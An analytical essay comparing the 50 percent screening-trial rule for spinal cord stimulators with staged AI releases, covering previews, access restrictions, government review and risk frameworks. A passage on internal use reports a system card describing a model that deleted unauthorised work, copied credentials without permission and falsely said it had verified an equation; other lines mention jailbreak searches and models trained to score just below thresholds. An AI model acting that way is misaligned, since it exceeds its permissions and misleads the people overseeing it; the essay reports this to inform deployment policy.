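# Temporary trials before permanent commitment: the 50 percent rule in spinal cord stimulation and the staged release of AI systems

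## The temporary trial and the 50 percent rule in spinal cord stimulation

Spinal cord stimulation (SCS) treats chronic pain with thin wires, called leads, that deliver electrical pulses next to the spinal cord. A generator under the skin powers them, often for years. Before surgeons implant the generator, most patients try a temporary system for some days, in what doctors call a screening trial. The implant usually goes ahead only if the patient's pain falls by at least half. A screening trial tests the treatment in one patient, unlike a randomised study, which assigns people to groups by chance.

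Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems make similar decisions. Many give a new system to a few users before opening it to everyone, and they cannot reverse every later step. For example, a company that has published a model's parameters for download cannot recall the copies. It is not yet clear whether the medical rule can help these companies. That depends largely on what the temporary trial measures, why doctors adopted it, and how well a good week predicts the following years.

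### Whom the treatment is for

SCS dates from 1967. *Towards Selective Trial Stimulation in Spinal Cord Stimulation* (Wiśniewski, Szczupak and Marcinkowska, 2026) lists several established uses, including pain that persists after back surgery, complex regional pain syndrome (severe pain, usually in a limb, that outlasts an injury) and nerve pain from diabetes. All of these can involve neuropathic pain, which comes from damaged or malfunctioning nerves. Doctors turn to SCS when drugs and other treatments have failed. Surgeons implant around 50,000 devices a year worldwide, according to *Evidence-based consensus guidelines on patient selection and trial stimulation* (Shanthanna, Eldabe and colleagues, 2023).

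The idea behind the treatment was that pulses to the nerve fibres that carry touch would "close a gate" to pain signals in the spinal cord. StatPearls (2026), a medical reference work, describes this as the original model and adds several later mechanisms. The screening trial is a gate in the separate sense used in project management, a decision point at which someone must show a stated result before the next stage begins.

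In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges which treatments the health service should fund. The evidence behind NICE's *Spinal cord stimulation for chronic pain of neuropathic or ischaemic origin* (2008) included a randomised study called PROCESS, in people whose pain had persisted after back surgery. After six months, 48 percent of the group assigned to a stimulator had at least 50 percent pain relief, against 9 percent of the group assigned to conventional care alone. The effect is large, but about half of the stimulator group still did not reach 50 percent relief, so a way to predict before the operation who will reach it would be very useful.

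### The two stages

The screening trial begins in an operating theatre, with the patient face down and lightly sedated. The clinician uses live X-ray to guide a needle into the epidural space, between the outer membrane around the spinal cord and the surrounding bone. One or more leads are threaded through the needle, most often to the middle of the back. Older forms of stimulation produce a tingling called paraesthesia, which has to overlap the painful area. The patient must therefore be alert enough to describe where the tingling is felt. Several newer forms relieve pain without producing any sensation. Once the leads are in position, the clinician removes the needle, fixes the leads to the skin and connects them to a generator outside the body.

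The patient then goes home. *Clinical effectiveness of spinal cord stimulation in managing refractory upper-extremity pain* describes a protocol in which patients leave with several stimulation settings and switch among them to find the best. The clinicians encourage them to keep up normal activity and avoid too much rest, since a week in bed would give a poor idea of life with the device. Some centres have patients record their pain scores in a diary before and during the trial, and *Sustainability of Pain Reduction from Trial Stimulation to Long-Term Follow-Up* draws on such diaries.

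If pain relief is insufficient at the return visit, the clinician removes the lead and the process usually ends. If relief is sufficient, the patient has a second operation, in which the surgeon places permanent leads, runs them under the skin to a pocket, typically near the beltline, and connects them to the generator implanted there.

Some centres instead anchor a permanent lead at the start, through an incision, and connect it to the external generator with a temporary extension. If the trial succeeds, the permanent implant needs less new hardware and the lead stays where it worked, but a failed trial is harder to reverse. *Screening trials of spinal cord stimulation for neuropathic pain in England* (Duarte, Houten and colleagues, 2022) puts the cost of removing permanent leads after a failed trial at £2,628, compared with £192 to £458 for temporary ones. *Does a screening trial for spinal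 cord stimulation* (Eldabe, Duarte and colleagues, 2020) cites wound infections in 6.5 percent of trials with anchored leads and 1.4 percent with temporary leads. The reversibility of the temporary stage therefore depends partly on its design, and some centres accept a less reversible trial to make the permanent implant easier.

### What counts as half

Patients usually rate their pain from 0, for none, to 10, for the worst imaginable. Relief is the drop in the score divided by the starting score. A patient who goes from 8 to 4 has 50 percent relief and passes, while one who goes from 8 to 5 has 37.5 percent and does not. Doctors call a patient who reaches the threshold a responder.

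Because the rule is a proportion, the same drop in pain score can give different results. A three-point drop is enough for someone who starts at 6 but not for someone who starts at 8. Patients can also pass without their pain becoming mild. Someone whose score falls from 10 to 5 counts as a responder, but still has pain at about the threshold NICE sets for considering the treatment, which is 50 on a 100-point scale.

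Clinicians can also get the percentage by asking the patient directly how much the pain has improved. The two methods can give different results. Shanthanna and colleagues lean towards the direct question, partly because equal steps on the scale need not mean equal changes in pain, but they rate the evidence for this preference as low in certainty.

Most definitions of success add conditions to the 50 percent threshold. An expert panel that Eldabe and colleagues cite wanted 50 percent pain relief along with stable or reduced pain medication and stable daily activity. The medication condition matters because a patient who takes more painkillers during the trial may credit the device with relief that came from the drugs. For stimulation that produces tingling, Shanthanna and colleagues also recommend that the tingling cover at least 80 percent of the painful area.

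They also say that a clinician may, case by case, count the trial a success when pain falls by less than half, if function improves by at least 50 percent or opioid use drops by more than 50 percent. StatPearls is looser and accepts a 50 percent improvement in pain "and/or" function. "The 50 percent rule" is therefore a fair name for what several related rules share, but two clinics could reach different verdicts on the same patient.

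### Where the rule came from and who requires it

Screening trials began in the early 1970s, a few years after the first use of SCS, and predicting pain relief years later was only part of their original purpose. Wiśniewski and colleagues trace them partly to the difficulty of positioning leads. The tingling had to cover the painful area, but small differences in lead position moved it, and no one could predict where it would land. A temporary lead let the surgeon correct the position before anchoring anything. Psychological screening was not yet standard, so the trial also gave clinicians a few days to see how a patient coped with the device.

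The threshold itself is less well supported. Shanthanna and colleagues describe a 50 percent reduction in pain as generally accepted and note that most studies use it, which is an argument from custom. The same figure was also the main measure of success in PROCESS, so the temporary trial and the later assessment of the treatment both require the same reduction in pain.

The bodies that require a screening trial do not all require 50 percent:

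- **NICE** recommends SCS for adults with neuropathic pain that has lasted at least six months despite conventional care, and only after a "successful trial of stimulation". It sets no percentage for success. Its "50 mm" is the severity of pain a patient needs to be considered, and is easy to misread as a pass mark. According to the British Pain Society's *Neurostimulation Guidance Consultation version*, a review in 2011 left the guidance unchanged.
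- **Medicare**, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers older people, has required trials since 1979, and other US insurers followed. The current rule, number 160.7, is CMS's *Electrical Nerve Stimulators*, from the agency that runs the programme. It pays for SCS only as "a late resort (if not a last resort)", after psychological as well as physical evaluation, and once a temporary electrode has demonstrably relieved pain. It names no amount of relief.
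- **The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)**, which regulates medical devices, wrote to healthcare providers in September 2020 to remind them to conduct a trial before any permanent implant. For one manufacturer's devices, FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* rules out patients who failed to get "effective pain relief" in a trial, again without a number.
- **The 2023 consensus guideline** does give the number. Shanthanna and colleagues recommend that patients show at least 50 percent relief on a validated measure, and they give this their highest grade. They make an exception to the trial itself for angina, pain caused by poor blood supply to the heart, where it may not be needed. They also warn readers not to treat the guideline as a practice standard.

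Private insurers can make the professional convention a condition of payment. Premera, a US insurer, covers a permanent stimulator only if a trial of at least three days reduces the patient's pain by at least 50 percent.

Specialists told NICE's committee that some patients pass the temporary trial and then get no benefit from the implant, while others who fail might have benefited. The committee kept the requirement on balance, noting that the key studies and the economic models had included people who had already passed a trial. That is a reasonable ground for caution about removing the requirement, but a weak one for believing that the trial predicts well.

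The FDA's letter relies on a different kind of evidence. MedTech Dive reported that the agency had reviewed 107,728 reports of problems with stimulators over four years, and that 28 percent of them cited inadequate pain relief. The FDA took this as a sign that adequate trials are needed. But such reports can come from patients who never had a trial or from patients who passed one and later lost their relief, and the count doesn't distinguish between them.

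### How long to watch

Most screening trials last 3 to 7 days, but they range from a few minutes of stimulation on the operating table to 28 days. National rules account for some of this variation. Shanthanna and colleagues list one week in the Netherlands, 10 days in France, 6 to 12 days in Germany and four weeks in Belgium.

A longer trial lets the patient judge the stimulation over more of ordinary life. It also gives the surgical pain time to fade, since that pain can last up to six days and make the original complaint harder to assess. In observational studies, longer trials have lower success rates, so a trial's length affects how strict a test it is. But the risk of infection grows with time, because the lead passes through the skin and bacteria colonise the exit site. Shanthanna and colleagues advise against going beyond 10 days in ordinary cases.

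The limit therefore reflects how long a wire can safely cross the skin, and there is no reason to expect lasting benefit to become clear in the same period. The limit changes with the hardware. Wiśniewski and colleagues describe a wireless system, with nothing crossing the skin, that allowed a 30-day trial with an infection rate of 1 percent.

### The vocabulary of a gate

A lasting success is a patient who would still have good relief long after the implant, and a lasting failure is one who would not. Describing how well a gate sorts these patients takes four terms. The base rate is the share of all candidates who would be lasting successes if everyone received the implant. Sensitivity is the share of lasting successes that pass the gate, and specificity is the share of lasting failures that it stops. Positive predictive value is the share of passing patients who turn out to be lasting successes,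 which is what a patient who has just passed wants to know.

Suppose 100 people try the temporary system, and 60 of them would have lasting success with a permanent implant. If the trial has a sensitivity of 90 percent, 54 of those 60 pass and 6 wrongly fail. If its specificity is 40 percent, 16 of the other 40 fail and 24 pass. Of the 78 who pass, 54 do well, so the positive predictive value is 69 percent, compared with a base rate of 60 percent. If the base rate were 30 percent, the same trial would have a positive predictive value of 39 percent. The example is invented, but its sensitivity and specificity lie within the ranges that Shanthanna and colleagues estimate from randomised studies, 77 to 100 percent and 35 to 53 percent respectively. Such estimates have a built-in weakness, because patients who fail the trial normally get no implant and nobody learns how they would have done with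 one.

The share of patients who pass the trial depends on how clinics select them. Duarte and colleagues suggest that English clinics use the trial to exclude the occasional non-responder from a group they have already judged suitable, while American clinics use it to help decide who is suitable. In England, about one patient in ten fails the trial. In two analyses of US insurance data, only 41 and 65 percent of trials led to an implant, but the two countries' payment systems also differ, and some patients who pass decline the operation.

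A screening trial can cost more than it saves if few patients fail it. Duarte and colleagues priced a trial at £2,687 and a rechargeable generator at £17,422, and calculated that routine trials would save the English health service money only if at least 14.4 percent of patients failed. Several of the team, including Duarte, have worked for or advised stimulator manufacturers, which would sell more implants without screening trials. Still, the one randomised study to compare implantation with and without a screening trial found no difference in pain at six months.

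### Four features that the comparison needs

The comparison with AI starts from a temporary stage that people can undo. For most patients, removing the lead returns them to their condition before the trial. Boston Scientific's *It’s Time to Put SCS to the Test*, a manufacturer's guide for patients, calls the trial "completely reversible". That is a little too strong, because complications, usually minor, occur in about 2 to 5 percent of trials, and bleeding after lead placement has on rare occasions killed patients.

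The next element is a benefit threshold, the minimum benefit someone must show before going further. It is useful because it is fixed before a hopeful patient or a keen surgeon has a result to argue for. Case-by-case exceptions weaken that protection, even when they are sensible.

The third feature is a single main outcome, pain. Medication, function and coverage are secondary conditions. Basing the verdict mainly on pain makes it easy to state but leaves out much of the patient's life.

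The fourth feature is a permanent stage that is hard to undo. NICE describes SCS as a whole as reversible, and a surgeon can take an implant out, but that requires another operation, after the health service has paid for the device and the patient has lived with its failure. The case for a gate rests on the implant being harder to remove than a temporary lead. If both came out as easily, patients could skip the trial and start with the implant.

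## How AI systems are released in stages today

In a staged release, an AI developer gives access to successively larger groups and decides between stages whether to continue. The usual order is internal use, outside testers, a limited preview for selected users or organisations, general access, and open weights, which means publishing the model's parameters for anyone to download. Few systems go through all five stages. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the leading American developers, keep their strongest models on computers they control and give customers access over the internet.

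OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator. It published the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, in February, and the largest, with 1.5 billion, in November. In between, it watched for misuse such as mass-produced fake news. Because each release made the model's weights public, OpenAI could not withdraw a version after publishing it, though it could delay the next one. Developers now more often release the same model to a gradually larger group of users.

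### What a developer can see and change

| Stage | Who has access | What the developer can observe | What it can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff | Detailed records of real work | Everything, including the model's training |
| Outside testers | Invited experts, sometimes government | Deliberate attacks on the safeguards | Training and safeguards |
| Limited preview | Selected users or organisations | Ordinary work by a small, unusual group | Safeguards, the list of users, the date of wider release |
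| General access | Anyone who accepts the terms | Use on a large scale, within privacy limits | Safeguards and individual accounts |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model | Only what users choose to make public | Later versions only |

Internal use can reveal problems with a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, describes what an automated monitor detected while staff used the model for programming. One user had authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. When the model could not find them, it deleted work on three others without asking. In another case, it wrote in a research draft that it had verified an equation when it had not. It also copied login credentials from one machine to another without permission. OpenAI found that serious behaviour of this kind was more frequent than with the previous model, though still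 rare.

OpenAI also rehearsed the release by taking past conversations with the older model, having the new one rewrite the final reply, and counting how many replies broke OpenAI's rules. From this it forecast, for example, that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would violate its harassment policy. When OpenAI checked the method on the older model, the forecasts for forbidden content were typically off by a factor of 1.2, and those for misaligned behaviour by a factor of 1.5. Doctors cannot rehearse a spinal cord stimulator by replaying a patient's last month with the device switched on. But OpenAI's rehearsal covers only the kinds of conversation people were already having, and people may start new kinds with a more capable model.

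Much of outside testers' work is red teaming, in which people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI hired outside experts and also used over 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat the safeguards across many subjects. Red teaming is a good way to learn how well a system withstands attack, but it provides very little evidence of whether the system helps anyone.

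General access brings in users nobody thought to invite earlier. The developer can still respond to how they use the model, because it runs on the developer's machines. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, with safeguards that block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. It said it would reduce the effect on harmless users as it learned from real use. Users whose requests are blocked can retry them on a weaker model. When a developer releases a model's weights openly, it cannot monitor how people use their copies or adjust the safeguards on them.

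### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI opened a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026. The company explained in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that the US government had asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners. TechSpot, citing The Information, reported that the request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy. Officials were reportedly worried about attacks on critical infrastructure and misuse by hostile governments.

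Around 20 companies had access to GPT-5.6 at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the launch, but it had not expected the government to approve each customer. The procedure was informal. OpenAI sent names and the government gave feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* calls this the first time an American lab had restricted a frontier model (one of the most capable) to customers on a state-approved list.

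Most of the concern was about hacking. Before the preview, OpenAI tested Sol against the Chromium and Firefox browsers. The model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore placed it below "Critical", the top level on its risk scale. During the preview, human testers continued to attack the safeguards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, ran its own tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions.

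The preview also had a purpose closer to that of the medical trial. Defensive security work can look like an attack, so the safeguards sometimes block or delay people doing legitimate work. OpenAI wanted to learn whether such users could "still complete normal work reliably and efficiently". This is the closest thing to a benefit test in the episode, but it falls short of one because OpenAI named no share of tasks that had to succeed, and it was checking whether the safeguards got in the way of useful work, not whether the model improved that work.

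The preview lasted 13 days. Late on 7 July, OpenAI announced that all three models would launch publicly on 9 July, and they did. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had approved the launch, but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. The official was right about the law, but OpenAI had limited its most important product for two weeks at the government's request, while saying openly that such a process should not become the long-term default.

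OpenAI did not say in its announcement what result would end the preview. The closest thing to a criterion was a remark, reported by Axios on the first day, that the government supported a wider launch, barring any concerns in the additional testing. Under that condition, release goes ahead unless somebody objects, and outsiders cannot tell what would have counted as a concern. OpenAI rated all three models "High" for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk in its June system card and again in July, so whatever persuaded officials in between was not a change in these ratings.

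Critics objected to this more than to the delay itself. Roytburg and Nolan reported that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that the country now had an informal licensing regime "with no consistent rules". Others pointed out that without published criteria or a way to appeal, officials could favour one company over another without anyone being able to prove it.

### Restricted access to Mythos

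In April 2026, Anthropic voluntarily limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing, because the model was unusually good at finding security flaws (Willison, 2026). It had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to fix the flaws before other people had similar tools.

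A screening trial mainly informs a decision about one patient. A week with a temporary stimulator does little to make the permanent one safer, apart from helping the surgeon position the lead. A limited preview of an AI system can reduce the risk of the next stage as well as measure it. Glasswing would have been worth running even if Anthropic had learned nothing from it, because every flaw that a partner repaired made a later wide release less dangerous.

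Anthropic later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that general access to models of this strength would require highly robust safeguards against misuse, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. This condition concerns risk, and Anthropic did not give a number or name a test for meeting it.

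On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions, to the general public. It released Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, to organisations that already had the preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Anthropic may well have developed sufficient safeguards in that time, but it had not said beforehand what they would have to achieve, so outsiders had to rely on its judgement.

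The Commerce Department soon used export controls to force Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for a time. The public has never seen the criteria it applied, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Fable 5 had returned by early July, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations with the government's approval. The latest version of Mythos still has no general release, but it is available to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

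For this class of model, the limited preview has become a lasting arrangement. The group of trusted users grows, and the public gets a related model with more safeguards. Anthropic said it hoped to make Mythos 5 more widely available, but gave no date. Spinal cord stimulation has no equivalent, because a lead that passes through the skin has to come out after a week or so, and someone then has to decide what happens next.

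### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, a few weeks before the GPT-5.6 preview. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking, including a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are above it. In the same 60 days, agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government early access to those models for up to 30 days.

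The order places the 30 days before release to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together, although news reports often describe the period as coming before public release. The government would thus get access first, trusted partners next and everyone else last. The order sets no length for the trusted-partner stage and no condition for ending it. It also rules out using this section of the order to create any mandatory licence. As Quartz (2026) observed, the GPT-5.6 preview went further than the order, because the government ended up curating the list of customers.

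The White House met its deadline but did not publish the result. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official explaining that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the White House meeting agreed to the arrangement.

Outsiders know its contents through people whom officials briefed. According to Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't define either phrase. During the 30-day government review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the one they meant to release, which is sensible because testing an early version may reveal little about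 the final product.

By September the companies were unsure of the framework's details. Officials had shown them the final text but had not let them scan or photograph it, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that they were more or less relying on memory. One source described the definition of a covered model as the government telling industry "you know what I mean". The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic questions that remained open, including which models the framework covers.

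The framework clearly excludes open models. Nobody can recall published weights, so publishing them is the step where the medical comparison would most strongly suggest a gate. A defender could reply that the strongest models are closed and that an open model seldom introduces a capability that no earlier model had. This is reasonable while the gap lasts, but an open model that catches up does not come with the closed model's safeguards.

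### What developers' own gates ask

The companies' own gates are older than the order and more public. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, Anthropic its Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. All three rely mainly on risk thresholds, which are levels of danger or dangerous capability above which a developer must either stop or add safeguards before proceeding. The developer names a capability that could lead to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and tests whether the model has it. If so, the developer holds the model back until it judges that safeguards have reduced the risk enough.

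The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has two capability levels. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development. GPT-5.6 was High in two areas and below High in a third, the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI released it after concluding that its safeguards would "sufficiently minimize" the risks. OpenAI writes down the capability levels in advance, but people judge whether each model's safeguards are sufficient.

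None of the three frameworks sets a minimum benefit that a model must show before release, though developers do cite benefits to justify releasing their models. In the system card, OpenAI argued that broad access to GPT-5.6 would improve security because the model is better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, and because this advantage for defenders may narrow as models improve. The argument is good if the testing behind it is right, but it accompanies the risk assessment and has no pass mark, so a model that was useless to defenders could have met the same thresholds.

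One can defend the omission because customers can stop paying for a model they find useless, so developers may feel that the market tests for benefit well enough. A patient can't get rid of a disappointing implant as easily, which is a large part of why doctors ask for evidence of benefit first.

A poor test also leads to opposite errors under the two kinds of threshold. If a temporary lead is poorly placed, the patient feels little relief and usually gets no implant. If testers fail to draw out a model's hacking ability, the model looks safer than it is and moves on to the next stage. OpenAI acknowledged this problem, noting that Sol had produced no complete attack "under the conditions tested" and that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might combine a model with other tools. It gave this uncertainty as one reason for a phased release.

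### Two gates with numbers

Cases are easier to count when an AI system has a narrow use. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of skin treatments. "Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions" (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes the stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample. The important change comes after patient 100, when a mistake can reach the patient before a doctor sees it.

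California's Department of Motor Vehicles grants permits for driverless cars in three steps: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. Revised rules that the department proposed in April 2025 would require manufacturers to complete a set number of test miles at each testing step before applying for the next permit: 50,000 for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy-duty vehicles.

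These mileage requirements set how much supervised experience a company must accumulate before it may apply for a permit. They resemble a rule that a screening trial must last a week. The 50 percent rule also requires a particular result by the end of the trial. California officials can still refuse a permit on safety grounds, but that decision rests on their judgement.

The rarer the feared event, the less such a count can establish. If an event has not occurred in *n* independent cases, we can be 95 percent confident that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. The rate of serious prescribing errors could therefore still be as high as 3 percent after 100 patients without one, or 0.6 percent after 500. That may be enough for an acne cream. The United States has somewhat more than one road death per 100 million miles driven, so a 50,000-mile trial could reveal that a car often brakes too late,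 but completing it without a death would provide almost no evidence about the risk of fatal crashes.

### How these gates compare with the 50 percent rule

| Gate | Benefit or risk | Fixed in advance | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCS 50 percent rule | Benefit | Yes, with case-by-case exceptions | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 preview | Mainly risk | No stated criterion | No |
| General access to Mythos-level models | Risk | A general condition, without a test | The condition only |
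| Executive order's threshold | Risk | Intended to be | No, it is classified |
| Developers' frameworks | Risk | Capability levels yes, adequacy of safeguards no | Yes |
| Utah prescribing pilot | Amount of supervised use | Yes | Yes |
| California permits, 2025 revision | Amount of supervised use | Yes | Yes |

Only the medical rule requires anyone to show that the technology works. The gates for the most capable AI systems test whether a model is too dangerous, and the two gates with clear numbers are based on how long people have observed the model.

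Fixing a threshold in advance and publishing it are separate safeguards. If the National Security Agency has set a classified threshold and keeps to it, the rule protects against officials changing it for a company they like, but outsiders have no way to check that they haven't. Some secrecy may be justified, because a developer that knows the exact test can train a model to score just below the limit. Medicine has a milder version of this problem, since a patient who badly wants the implant may know which pain score will secure it, but medical guidelines publish the score anyway. The government could publish the threshold and keep the test questions secret, as examination boards do.

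## What passing the temporary trial predicts

The 50 percent rule requires evidence that the treatment works, but results from a week with a temporary lead are useful evidence only if they predict results over years with an implant. Doctors had been running screening trials for more than four decades before anyone tested this in a randomised study. The requirement itself made it harder to test, because where every patient must pass a screening trial before getting an implant, there are no unscreened implant patients for comparison.

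### TRIAL-STIM

In the TRIAL-STIM study, Eldabe, Duarte and colleagues (2020) enrolled 105 patients at three UK centres between June 2017 and September 2018. All had neuropathic pain of at least 5 out of 10, and a team of specialists had already judged each of them suitable for spinal cord stimulation. A computer randomly assigned 54 patients to have a screening trial first and 51 to go straight to implantation.

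Surgeons still made a brief check in the direct group. They went ahead if the tingling covered at least 80 percent of the painful area and the patient didn't dislike it. If the device produced no tingling, they checked that the leads were in the right place. Forty-nine of the 51 patients received an implant. In the screening group, seven withdrew early and 47 had the screening trial, which lasted nine days on average. Of these, 42 (89 percent) passed and received an implant. Patients and doctors knew who was in which group, but the researchers who recorded the outcomes did not.

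Neither group did better than the other, though the team had expected the direct group to. After six months, average pain had fallen from 7.5 to 4.3 with screening and from 7.5 to 4.5 without it. Fifteen of 41 patients in the screening group were responders (37 percent), against 19 of 48 in the direct group (40 percent). The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in pain extended to 1.2 points at most, below the 2 points that the study's planners had taken as the smallest difference that matters to patients. This is fairly good evidence that screening has no large effect on average pain.

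The results after three years were similar. Eldabe, Nevitt and colleagues (2022) found 10 responders among 30 patients in the screening group (33 percent) and 11 among 36 in the direct group (31 percent). By then they had lost touch with more than a third of the original participants.

The finding of equal pain is weaker evidence against screening than it seems, because a screening trial mostly works by withholding implants. Even if it withheld exactly the implants that were going to fail, average pain would be about the same in both groups, since those patients would have had little relief either way. To judge the trial's accuracy, we need to know how patients fared after passing it and how many pointless operations it prevented. It prevented at most five among 47 patients. Screening did not lead to fewer removals either. Over three years, surgeons removed three devices in the screening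 group and one in the direct group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### What a pass adds

Six-month results exist for 41 of the patients assigned to screening:

| | At least 50% relief at six months | Less than 50% relief | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the screening trial | 15 | 24 | 39 |
| Failed the screening trial | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 26 | 41 |

All 15 patients with lasting relief had passed the trial, so the sensitivity is 100 percent. Only 2 of the 26 patients without lasting relief had failed it, so the specificity is 8 percent. Of the 39 patients who passed, 15 had lasting relief, so the positive predictive value is 38 percent.

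Bayes' rule gives the effect of a pass on a patient's chances. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds after a pass = odds before × (sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity))

The term in the outer brackets is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often lasting successes pass with how often lasting failures pass. Here it is 1.00 ÷ 0.92, or about 1.08. The base rate among these 41 patients was 15/41, about 37 percent, which is odds of 0.58. Multiplying by 1.08 gives odds of 0.63, so a successful screening trial raised a patient's estimated chance of lasting relief from 37 to 38 percent. A likelihood ratio of 10 would have raised it to 85 percent.

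Much of this weakness comes from how few patients failed the temporary trial. If a share *b* of candidates would succeed without screening and a share *p* pass the trial, the success rate among those who pass cannot exceed *b*/*p*. With a base rate of 37 percent and a pass rate of 89 percent, that ceiling is 41 percent. Screening could not have done much better than it did, even if none of the five patients who failed would have succeeded with a permanent implant.

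The samples are also small. The specificity estimate, 2 out of 26, is compatible with a true value from about 1 to 25 percent. Eldabe and colleagues give the positive predictive value a confidence interval of 36 to 41 percent. That is surprisingly narrow for 39 patients and seems to treat the base rate as known. An ordinary calculation from 15 out of 39 gives roughly 23 to 55 percent.

### The case for screening

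The 2023 guideline recommends a screening trial for most patients despite these results. Shanthanna and colleagues object that TRIAL-STIM was small, mixed several pain conditions, and had few patients who failed and a low rate of responders. They also reasonably object to the brief check on the operating table. TRIAL-STIM compared about a week of testing at home with a few minutes of testing in surgery, after specialists had already chosen the patients carefully. It did not compare screening with no selection at all. Eldabe and Duarte sat on the guideline panel, which approved all its recommendations unanimously, so the disagreement is narrower than the two publications suggest.

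Three of the five patients who failed also dropped out before six months. If all three had reached 50 percent relief, the sensitivity would fall to 83 percent. If none had, the specificity would rise to 17 percent. The predictive value would stay at 38 percent in both cases, because it is calculated only from patients who passed, but the base rate for comparison would be 41 percent in the first case and 34 percent in the second. On the assumption most favourable to screening, a pass therefore raised the chance of success by four percentage points.

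Other studies report far better predictive values. *Acute vs. prolonged screening for spinal cord stimulation in chronic pain* (Weinand, Madhusudan and colleagues, 2003) looked back at 54 patients who had a 15-minute test during surgery and then about five days of temporary stimulation. After an average of nine months with the implant, 82 percent of patients who had passed the short test still had good relief (31 of 38), as did 86 percent of those who had passed the long one (31 of 36).

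The pass rates weaken this apparent support for screening. The 15-minute test passed 53 of 54 patients, so it can hardly have sorted them, and its 82 percent is close to the base rate for that clinic's patients. The five-day test added about four percentage points. Weinand and colleagues saw a possible case for keeping only the short test. Eldabe and colleagues attribute the gap between the two studies to the higher share of long-term responders in the older one, which may reflect a narrower group of patients, a single centre and a retrospective design.

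Most of the difference in predictive value can come from the base rate among the patients. The next table shows this by applying four estimates of accuracy to base rates of 37 percent, as in TRIAL-STIM, and 82 percent, as in Weinand's clinic.

| Source of the estimate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio | Chance after a pass, starting from 37% | Starting from 82% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
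| TRIAL-STIM, observed | 100% | 8% | 1.08 | 38% | 83% |
| TRIAL-STIM, missing patients counted as true failures | 100% | 17% | 1.21 | 41% | 84% |
| Shanthanna and colleagues, lowest figures | 77% | 35% | 1.18 | 41% | 84% |
| Shanthanna and colleagues, highest figures | 100% | 53% | 2.13 | 55% | 90% |

The bottom row is the best case for screening. A rise from 37 to 55 percent would matter to a patient deciding on surgery, and a trial that screened out half of all lasting failures would spare many people a useless implant. But this row combines the highest sensitivity with the highest specificity, which may come from different studies. The lowest figures give a rise of only four points.

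Screening could also raise the success rate more where more patients fail the trial. In the US insurance data, only 41 and 65 percent of screening trials led to an implant. If the base rate of success is 37 percent, at most 88 and 57 percent of patients who passed could succeed, respectively. Eldabe and colleagues accept that their results may not apply in such settings, but add that recent US randomised studies had pass rates close to Europe's.

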